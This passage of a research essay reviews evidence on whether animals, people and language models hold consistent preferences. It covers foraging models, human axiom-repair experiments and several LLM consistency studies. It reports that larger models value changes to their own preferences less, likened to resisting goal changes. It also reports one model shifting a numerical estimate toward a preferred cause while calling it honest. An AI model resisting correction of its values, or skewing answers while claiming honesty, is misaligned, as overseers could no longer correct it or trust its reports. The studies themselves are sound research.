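Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found that an animal can have the best chance of surviving even though its choices form a cycle. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, give the numbers. The animal starves if its energy reserves fall to zero, and it can store at most 40 units. It uses one unit in each period and can feed in one of three patches:

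| Patch | Chance of finding 2 units | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal should choose patch B over patch A, C over B, and A over C. C is better than B because it has more food and the same danger. The other two choices depend on what the animal could do after a run of bad luck.

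In each period, the animal's reserves rise or fall by one unit. If we ignore the storage limit and the predators, the probability that an animal with x units will eventually starve in a patch is the ratio of the chance of a fall to the chance of a rise, raised to the power x. With 10 units left, that probability is (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or about 13%, in patch B, and (0.25/0.75)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000, in patch C. So an animal that can go to C can safely stay in A until its reserves run low, while an animal whose only alternative is B must start building up its reserves much earlier. Houston and colleagues compare an available option, even one the animal isn't currently choosing, to insurance.

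In a related 2014 model by John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston, foods take different amounts of time to eat. The best choices between pairs of foods can again form a cycle, according to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*. A summary from the University of Bristol, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, compares this to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose one house would earn $70,000 in twelve months and another $30,000 in three. If nothing else is coming up this year, the developer should buy the first. If a third house that would earn $60,000 in nine months will come on the market in the spring, the developer should buy the second now and the third later, for a total of $90,000.

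These cycles disappear if we describe the options more fully. "Patch A with C nearby" and "patch A with only B nearby" lead to different futures, and the animal ranks those futures by one consistent standard, its chance of survival. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* argues that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option itself. A trader also could not easily exploit the animal. He would have to offer it all three patches in turn, and an animal that knew all three were available would no longer make the choices that formed the cycle.

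The foraging models show that an observer who sees only pairwise choices can mistake a good plan for a preference cycle, not that inconsistency helps an agent. Tsetsos's chooser is different because it was trying to compare the options' totals and still chose in a cycle, which no further fact about the options would justify.

### Does inconsistency cost people anything?

If inconsistency did people much harm, psychologists should have found examples. Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for them. Among 107 articles on money pumps, they found none in which someone was repeatedly exploited because of cyclic preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, only four tested whether the reversals left people worse off. In those four, people soon reversed less often or lost less by doing so. None of 200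 publications on choices that change when an irrelevant option is added showed that the inconsistency harmed anyone.

Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. Participants in that study bet as if two statements were more likely to both be true than one of them alone, but the stakes were hypothetical.

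Arkes and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence that inconsistency is harmful does not show that it is harmless. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, and others may have found none and not published. The searches are also weak evidence about money pumps, since few people outside a laboratory meet a trader who knows their preference cycles and can offer the right trades in the right order.

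A consistent belief can also be badly wrong. Someone who gives a 99% probability to HIV not causing AIDS, and 1% to HIV causing it, is consistent. Someone who gives 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS and 1% to it not causing AIDS is inconsistent, and a bookmaker could earn 0.9 cents by selling them a bet on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that the South African government's similar belief that HIV does not cause AIDS led to some 330,000 deaths.

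Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, for several probabilities connected with a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another and whether they matched the scientific evidence. Consistency and accuracy were uncorrelated, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Arkes and colleagues know of one study in which inconsistent people did better. More than 800 people were given 72 problems, and those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. This one study can't show that the inconsistency caused the higher earnings.

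### The best program for the hardware

Defenders of the prediction can reply that an agent with a consistent design may still make inconsistent choices. Arkes and colleagues describe a dinner guest who takes an apple if two are left in the basket but takes nothing if only one is left. If we look only at his choices, the second apple changes his preference between one apple and none. But he follows the same rule in both cases, which is never to take the last apple.

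Russell and Subramanian make this idea precise with their notion of bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected score in the given environment. Omohundro's definition of a rationally shaped system is almost the same.

A designer who compares programs by their expected scores has consistent preferences among them, even if the programs themselves choose inconsistently. The best program may use selective integration if it runs on a noisy brain, or be greedy if it must make thousands of linked decisions in limited time. In both cases, the designer would reject a consistent program because its expected score is lower.

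This preserves part of Omohundro's argument. His agent modifies itself to get more of what it wants, and it can still do that by moving to better programs. All three results in favour of inconsistency depend on a consistent standard of success. Camara scores his agent by the expected square root of its winnings, Tsetsos and colleagues by accuracy, and Houston and colleagues by survival. None of the results shows that an agent without such a standard would do well.

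But the prediction loses much of its content. An observer can test whether an agent's choices satisfy the axioms by offering it a few options. It is harder to test whether the agent's program is the best for its hardware, because almost any program is best for some combination of machine, environment and utility function. For example, a program that always takes the same action is best on a machine that can do nothing else. This is Shah's objection applied to programs instead of actions.

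The claim that an inconsistent agent can do better is testable if we specify the machine, environment and goal before we look at the behaviour. Tsetsos and colleagues used their model to predict that people with noisier decision-making would weigh values more selectively, and then tested that prediction. For a future AI system, nobody can yet specify all three well enough to say which inconsistencies the best program would keep.

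### Whether the advantage lasts

If inconsistency pays only because of an agent's limits, we might expect the advantage to shrink as the agent grows more capable.

That seems right for noise. In the example with totals of 13 and 12, an agent could run the whole comparison nine times and average the results. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error falls from 3 to 1, and the best of the three values of w falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A digital computer can also store its running scores almost exactly, so an artificial agent may have little late noise to begin with.

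Computational hardness is more difficult to overcome. With enough computing power, an agent can maximise exactly over any fixed set of decisions, and the greedy agent loses its advantage. But the work of trying every combination of tickets doubles with each new counter, just as the work of checking beliefs doubles with each new statement. If Camara's conjectures hold, an agent whose decisions multiply faster than its computer can handle will always have some menus where it must either be inconsistent or fall far short of the best result.

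How often an agent would meet such menus is a separate question. An agent like the one in *Tractable Choice*, which uses an exact method until its time runs out, would be consistent on most menus. Yudkowsky's prediction would still hold if people found the remaining inconsistencies hard to foresee. The greedy rule may be an exception, because anyone who knows an agent uses it can predict that the order of the counters may affect its choices. The agent could reduce the damage by trying several orders and keeping the best result, though with nine counters it probably wouldn't try all 362,880.

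## Do people repair their inconsistencies when they see them?

People are the only agents known to notice their own inconsistencies, argue about them and sometimes correct them. At a meeting in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make two choices between lotteries. Savage's theory of rational choice rested on axioms much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and his answers violated one of them. On reflection, he reversed a preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais maintained that Savage's original answers were reasonable.

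### Arguments on both sides

Savage broke the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. It says that if two lotteries pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect which lottery an agent prefers. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices that tested this principle, showed them written arguments about what they had chosen, and let them choose again. Few changed their answers, and the most common pattern was still to break the axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that the sample was small and the choices hypothetical, but that a recent version with real payments confirmed the result.

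In that version, 147 subjects chose between lotteries with tickets numbered from 1 to 100. Tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery the subject took, so by Savage's axiom only the first 25 should matter. Each subject then read one argument against their own choices. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 switched to obeying it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's, so the total number breaking it went from 60 to 61.

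The kind of violation did change. At first, subjects broke the axiom about equally often in each of the two possible directions. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 followed the pattern that Allais defends rather than the opposite one, which had no defender.

### Choosing the rules first

People may also change an answer because an expert has just told them it looks wrong. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reduced this pressure by letting subjects pick their own rules before seeing any lotteries. The main experiment had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and real money depended on every decision.

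Nielsen and Rehbeck had subjects decide, for each of six axioms, whether to apply it as a rule to a later choice or make that choice themselves. Coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. About 85% of subjects chose to apply each axiom. To check that subjects were not simply agreeing with whatever they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A if one prefers A to B and B to C. That rule produces the taxi agent's cycle, and 11% of subjects chose it.

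Subjects then made 33 lottery choices of kinds that had led people to choose inconsistently in earlier experiments. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it. The difference could be due to chance.

Finally, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and the choices they had made. For instance, a subject might have picked a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a third lottery, then picked the 40% chance of $6 when the third lottery was removed. Subjects could change a choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. The table gives the results in per cent, and a few subjects did something else.

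| Rule | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit it | Changed choices to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant options: the favourite among three also wins when one of the others is gone | 63 | 19 | 2 | 78 | 14 (of 42 conflicts) |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17 | 5 | 66 | 0 (of 22) |
| Repetition: choose the same way each time | 52 | 13 | 0 | 79 | 43 (of 7) |
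| Branch independence: if two lotteries share an outcome, replacing it in both changes nothing | 22 | 41 | 0 | 55 | 25 (of 8) |
| Independence | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 24 (of 29) |
| Dominance: take the lottery with at least as good a chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 49 | 21 | 29 | 44 (of 16) |
| All | 468 | 37 | 13 | 47 | 20 (of 124) |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards, since subjects who settled a conflict sided with the axiom 79% of the time. The last column, which roughly shows how often people go along with any rule they have ticked, is a reason to limit that conclusion to certain axioms. Only irrelevant options and transitivity show a gap over this baseline that is both wide and based on more than a handful of cases.

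Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Reconsidering mistakes*, after reanalysing the original data and running a new experiment on irrelevant options with 451 subjects. They confirm that people want to follow the axioms, but find evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for those same two rules. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more demanding rules even after someone points them out.

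Nielsen and Rehbeck's follow-up, with 500 people online, found a similar result. It tested only independence, which 75% of subjects endorsed. When their choices conflicted with the rule, 31% changed the choices to fit it. Subjects who had endorsed the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that one equally often. Everyone also answered ten questions in the style of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to obey independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among people with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the rule. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that more reflective people move toward the axiom.

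### Breaking a rule on purpose

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the 2022 design favoured the axioms. Subjects saw the axioms beside absurd opposites, which may have made the axioms look better than they would have alone. Subjects could also revise a lottery choice only if they had first endorsed the axiom it broke, so people who rejected an axiom and kept breaking it were not counted.

Their version had 237 subjects in Bonn and four axioms, without the opposites. Subjects reviewed all their choices related to a rule at once, whether or not there was a conflict. The lotteries were ones where a person might have a reason to break the rule, such as this pair:

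| Chance | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first also has a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for the second, so the first dominates. But someone who chooses the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that the second would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries at smaller stakes, 42% of 90 subjects chose the second.

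Herweg and colleagues' subjects endorsed the rules less often than Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects in Ohio. 83% still endorsed dominance, but only 40% endorsed branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the subject ended up endorsing the rule and changing the choices that broke it, and intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 violations that fit either definition, 167 were intentional and 73 were mistakes. For dominance, though, the two types were about equally common.

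If getting nothing after passing up €30 counts as a worse outcome than simply getting nothing, the intentional violators may not be inconsistent, in which case they have nothing to repair.

One design makes the rules look attractive and the other gives people reasons to break them, but in both, endorsing a rule beforehand did not make people more likely to follow it. Herweg and colleagues also report that in experiments where people reconsider earlier choices without any explanation of an axiom, their choices tend to move toward expected utility. So people do repair some inconsistencies, but which ones they repair depends on the rule and on whether they can see a reason for breaking it.

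### Consistency, age and wealth

If repair is worthwhile, people with more education or more at stake might be more consistent. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch households. Each decided 25 times how to divide a budget between two accounts. For example, the budget might buy 80 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or a mixture such as 40 and 25. The computer then picked one account at random, and the subject kept only the points in it, at €0.25 each.

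Choi and colleagues measured consistency with the Afriat index, the fraction to which all of a person's budgets must be reduced for their choices to agree with one another. The average was 0.88, compared with 0.95 for students and staff in an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley. People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points above people with low incomes, and people with high education scored 2.6 points above people with low education. Men scored 2.4 points above women, and young people scored 5.1 points above old people.

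Choi and colleagues then compared each person's score with the wealth of the household whose finances that person managed. Among households with similar income, education and composition, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth. At the sample's median wealth of €93,000, 18% is about €17,000. The estimate barely changed when they controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. More consistent people were also more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law favours.

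This seems to conflict with the finding that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs about cancer screening. However, one study tested experts' beliefs about a single question, while the other tested choices across a whole population. Consistency also isn't enough for choosing well. A subject who always puts everything into the first account gets a perfect consistency score, even when the second account would give more points for the same budget.

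The correlation with wealth is good evidence that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, but it is not evidence of self-repair, because Choi and colleagues measured each person once and never showed anyone their own violations. Consistent choices may build wealth, managing wealth may train people to choose consistently, or some general skill may produce both. If people steadily repaired their preferences over a lifetime, we would expect older people to be more consistent than younger people, but they were less consistent. Older people also differ from younger people in schooling and mental speed, so this comparison can't settle the matter either. Testing for self-repair would require measuring the same people repeatedly and telling some of them about their violations in between.

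### Do people want to become more rational?

Omohundro cited the human wish for self-improvement as evidence for his prediction. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, objected that if people who seek self-improvement support the prediction, people who don't should count against it, or else Omohundro's idea of self-improvement is too narrow. Many people do not try to become more rational, and some avoid it. Armstrong quoted the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit make people fitter to act for Satan. Other people give up some of their mental ability for pleasures, or turn down demanding careers.

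Omohundro's defenders reply that his claim concerns rationality as an instrument. People want money in order to spend it, and spending it on a holiday doesn't show that they never wanted it. Likewise, a person who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading an instrument for something they want for its own sake. Becoming more rational may also be less worthwhile for people than for an AI, because people learn slowly, have few productive years, and heavily discount the future. Suppose a course would save someone $50 a year for 30 years and take up $600 worth of their time. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the savings are worth about $770 today, so the course is worth taking. At 10%, they are worth about $470, which is less than the value of the time.

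The reply answers the objection as Armstrong stated it, but if any refusal to improve can count as a sensible trade, human behaviour is useless as evidence for Omohundro. A more testable version of the claim is that people will repair more when repair takes less effort, and Nielsen and Rehbeck have some evidence on that. In one version of their experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they endorsed more rules and then faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last, which fits the idea that people stop repairing when they get tired. But the online experiment made repair easier by offering to replace subjects' choices with those the rule would make, and subjects accepted no more often than the students had changed theirs by hand. Online subjects are less attentive, so this comparison is weak, but effort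 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Agents that can edit themselves

These subjects came closest to self-modification when they handed a future choice to a rule. When they made the choices themselves, they broke rules they had endorsed, because approving of a rule isn't enough to make a person follow it. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, approving a rule and following it could be nearly the same step. People's endorsements may therefore be a better guide to such an agent than their choices, although the drop from 82% to 40% for branch independence suggests that endorsement depends heavily on presentation.

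People get tired and have trouble with mixed lotteries, but a machine may not. It could check a choice against independence as easily as against transitivity, so the large share of conflicts that people left alone is a poor guide to what it would do. The intentional violations are a better guide. An agent that cares about regret, as some of the subjects in Bonn seemed to, would have no reason to remove that concern merely because it could.

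Direct access to its own code would also make an agent's bad edits persist. Of the 87 subjects who obeyed Savage's axiom at first, 33 broke it after reading one short argument, but they could change their minds again the next day. An agent that rewrote its decision rule after reading the same argument might then protect the new rule, as the taxi agent would protect whichever ranking it adopted first.

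The subjects also had help that a self-editing agent would lack. In both Ohio and Bonn, the experimenters found the relevant choices and showed them alongside the rule. Neither team then tested subjects on new lotteries to see whether those who had corrected a choice would break the same rule again.

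## Do larger language models have more consistent preferences?

Language models are programs that learn to predict text and that developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Because developers release them in many sizes, researchers can put the same thousands of questions to each one and test whether larger models give fewer contradictory answers.

### What a scaling result would have to show

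A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values learned in training. If larger models score higher on a measure of consistency, that supports the argument for repair only under certain conditions.

Shah's construction supplies a utility function for any list of choices, so a good fit to choices already made is little evidence that a model's preferences are consistent. A better test is whether the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fit, or whether the model's choices stay consistent when a researcher alters the options slightly.

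Comparisons also have to separate the effect of size from the effect of later training. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train it to follow instructions and give useful answers, a stage called post-training. A company may post-train its large models differently from its small ones, or train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation.

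The preferences must also guide action. An inconsistent agent loses resources through its actions, so a ranking that appears only when someone asks for it could be perfectly consistent and still have no effect on what the agent does otherwise.

If larger models have more consistent preferences, the most likely cause is their training, not changes they make to themselves. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can't repair its inconsistencies by answering a questionnaire. Training fits the route Grace described, in which the process that produces an agent makes it more consistent.

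### What each view predicts

None of the following writers made predictions about questionnaires for language models, so this table extends their arguments to that case:

| View | What to expect of larger models |
|---|---|
| Omohundro | All kinds of contradiction become rarer, until removing more would use more resources than it saves |
| Yudkowsky | Large contradictions that a person could name in advance disappear, and small or obscure ones may remain |
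| Grace | Contradictions become rarer only where something detects them and responds, so there may be no clear trend |
| Bales | Consistency improves mainly in situations that models often meet, or where others might exploit them |
| Camara, Tsetsos and colleagues | Some contradictions remain because the best available program produces them |
| Shah, Ngo | Even a clear trend toward consistent answers would reveal little about what models will do |

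### Forced choices among 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported that preferences become more consistent as models scale up. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, which outcome they would prefer from pairs of these, presenting each pair in both orders and counting how often the model chose each outcome.

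They then fitted a model of noisy choice to the counts. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the average utility of the parrot is 1 higher than that of another outcome, and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. If the formula fits well, the answers look like the output of one ranking with some noise.

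Mazeika and colleagues ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Cycles also became rarer, occurring in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes for the largest models. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of such sets, because two of the eight ways to settle three pairs are cycles. But 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 1% would still leave around 207,000 cycles.

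The stronger models also assigned lotteries values closer to their expected utilities. This held even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when comparing a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

The trend is good evidence that models with higher scores on the MMLU exam give more consistent answers. It is weaker evidence about size, because MMLU measures capability, which also depends on training data and method. It is unclear how much of the trend reflects preferences. A model that misreads some descriptions will contradict itself even if its preferences are consistent, and reading more accurately would raise both its MMLU score and its consistency.

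One result in the same paper suggests that larger models are less consistent in how they value delayed payments. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts one to sixty months later. As models got larger, a hyperbolic curve fit their choices better and an exponential curve fit them worse. An exponential discounter reduces a payment's value by the same fraction for each month of delay, so its ranking of two dated payments never changes as time passes. A hyperbolic discounter's ranking can reverse. Suppose it divides a payment due in t months by 1 + 0.1t. It prefers $1,000 now (worth $1,000) to $1,080 in a month ($982), but it prefers $1,080 in thirteen months ($470) to $1,000 in twelve ($455). A trader could charge it a small fee to switch from the $1,000 to the $1,080 and, a year later, another fee to switch back.

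Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the hyperbolic curve as a sign that models put considerable weight on the distant future. They did not test for preference reversals, since every question offered an immediate payment. But if the curve describes the models' choices in general, larger models would be moving toward a well-known human inconsistency, probably learned from human text.

### Resistance to changed values, and values that converge

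Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models accept changes to their preferences. Suppose a model gives a cure for a disease a utility of 3 and the parrot a utility of 1. They added an outcome in which the model will in future prefer the parrot to the cure, and measured its utility. They called the difference of 2 the severity of the reversal. In larger models, more severe reversals tended to have lower utility.

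This resembles Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the trend does not show that present models actively resist people who try to change them. Part of the trend may also arise because larger models answer less randomly, and random answers push any correlation toward zero.

Models with higher exam scores also had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. There would be no particular reason to expect this if each agent repaired its own preferences independently, because a preference cycle can usually be removed in several equally small ways, and different agents could choose different ones. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the utilities converge because developers train their models on overlapping text.

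### Ladders of graded statements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each statement they took from Mazeika's list. Each set forms a ladder, for example from receiving a very poor generator to receiving an excellent one. Human validators picked out 35 ladders that needed revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked whether each ladder's order was clear. After these checks, 100 ladders remained.

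For each ladder, the researchers had each model choose between the ladder's seven versions and the same 30 outside statements, asking twenty times for each pair. They counted a model as consistent on a ladder and an outside statement if the share of times it chose the ladder's version never fell from one step to the next. For example, shares of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but changing the fifth share to 48% makes the sequence fail because it is then lower than the fourth.

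The table shows how many of the 3,000 sequences passed for six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, which means that the model writes out its working before it answers:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of its family) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of its family) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
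| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model was the most consistent, and the smallest model with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. That holds for every GPT-5.4 model, but reasoning added little to Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron and lowered GLM-4.5's score by nearly nine points.

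When models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Some failures are therefore preference cycles, in which a model might prefer the fifth version to the fourth, the fourth to an outside statement, and the outside statement to the fifth.

Many failures are much milder than that. For example, a model fails the test if it chooses the fourth version 95% of the time and the fifth 90%, even though it clearly prefers both to the outside statement. The best-fitting sequences that never dipped explained an average of 93% of the variation in the models' choices. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons and found that a version's position on its ladder helped predict choices in the other 20%. So the models' choices mostly move in the right direction, with frequent local reversals.

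The test is also lenient towards a model that rejects every version on a ladder, from worst to best. Such a model passes because it never chooses the ladder's version less often as that version improves. Rejecting them all may be reasonable, for example if the versions are generators and the alternative is saving a life. But a model can therefore score well without responding to the differences the ladder is designed to test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of sequences with a statistically detectable upward trend, at 58% with reasoning and 63.5% without. It also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

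Among models with reasoning on, the pass rate varied by topic, from 89% for life and species to 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, and so answer less consistently on topics where people disagree. This claim rests on little data, since only four ladders concerned life and species and three concerned personal freedom.

### Choosing between portfolios

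Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on a narrower problem, choosing between two investments described only by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. For seven open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, the researchers measured the strength of each preference from the scores the model computes before it picks a word. For the other five, they mostly inferred it from repeated answers.

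Every model respected dominance, favouring an investment that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster took sets of three investments in which two answers implied an order, and checked whether the third answer agreed. Their text gives scores from 0.957 to 1.000, although their table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. A model that answered at random would score 0.5.

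The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In this version of the rule, adding a third investment that is worse than the other two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. The index is 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change, so it equals 1 when the odds stay the same and 0.5 when they triple. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

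Two families of models appear in the study in two sizes, which allows a rough comparison. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages:

| Model | Parameters | Transitivity | Index for irrelevant options | Typical change in the odds | The same change in terms of expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6 times | 3.0 points |
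| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1 times | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2 times | 2.6 points |

In both families the larger model has slightly better transitivity and a clearly worse index for irrelevant options. But the larger models also respond more strongly to everything, including improvements in return. One extra percentage point of expected return shifts the log-odds about four times as much for the 70-billion-parameter Llama as for the smaller Llama. The last column corrects for this by giving the increase in expected return that would move the model as much as the irrelevant option does. On that measure one family improves with size and the other barely changes, so the larger models no longer look less consistent.

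These violations seldom change what a model would choose. Buchanan and Foster report that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable while their intensity shifts, so the instability affects choices only when two options are nearly tied. Transitivity may also be easy to achieve here because each option has only two numbers. A model could avoid cycles just by scoring each investment as its return minus a penalty for risk.

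### How averaging can create a ranking

Moral choices are harder to reduce to a formula. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short scenes and asked which scene was worse. Each scene showed the violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers used six sets of scenes, graded by severity, and presented each set in two orders. This produced twelve sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all. All five models answered without reasoning.

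Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weakest test, which required some ranking of the seven principles to agree with every majority choice. Random answers would almost never pass, since only about one in 416 ways of settling the 21 pairs forms a ranking. A stricter test required the model to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. A third test allowed a model to draw on several rankings, and 13 sets passed.

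Reversing the order of the scenes changed a model's ranking, or the way it contradicted itself, in 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one case, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models passed the weakest test, and their rankings looked alike. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A small example shows how averaging can do this. Suppose a model's chance of judging one violation worse than another depends on the order of the scenes:

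| Judgment | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyalty is worse than unfairness | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Unfairness is worse than disrespect | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Disloyalty is worse than disrespect | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the majority judgments form a cycle because disrespect is judged worse than disloyalty. In the reversed order, they form the opposite cycle. The averages give a ranking without a cycle, with disloyalty at the top, but the model did not follow that ranking in either order.

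This helps explain why researchers disagree. Mazeika and colleagues combined answers over both orders and several wordings before they looked for cycles, and Buchanan and Foster also corrected for the order of the options. These are sensible ways to estimate a stable preference from noisy answers, but an agent that trades meets each offer in one order and one wording. A dealer who chooses how to present his offers could exploit a contradiction that disappears in the averages.

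The studies also count different things as failures. A cycle among broad outcomes requires three majority choices to form a loop, while a single dip is enough to fail on a ladder. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are also close together in a model's ranking, so small effects of wording can change its choice between them, whereas two unrelated news events may be far apart. A model with the same underlying preferences in both tests could therefore produce few cycles among Mazeika's outcomes and fail on many ladders.

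Sensitivity to the order of the options also bears on Yudkowsky's prediction, because people can name this contradiction in advance and researchers routinely design their tests around it. Buchanan and Foster point out that a model that nearly always picks the same position loses nothing by doing so when the two options are identical. In the moral comparisons, however, the order changed most of the rankings. Yudkowsky could reply that these models are not yet capable enough for his claim to apply, or that training has not yet penalized this contradiction enough to remove it.

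### Do the preferences guide action?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences among outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt promised that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

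Other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was for. They favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The result was the same for all seven models and all four tasks. The models could do better, since work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

This is strong evidence that a consistent ranking need not act as an incentive, but the reason is unclear. The models may not have treated the promised donation as real. Whether an outcome is plainly good or bad may also matter more than its place in a ranking. When the prize would fund something harmful, models produced worse work than when the prompt named no cause, and their work won only 40.5% of comparisons.

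Other experiments have found values that do affect models' behavior. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates toward the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 54 million spots, then repeatedly revised the figure until it reached 36 million, below the 40 million threshold, while stating that its answer was honest.

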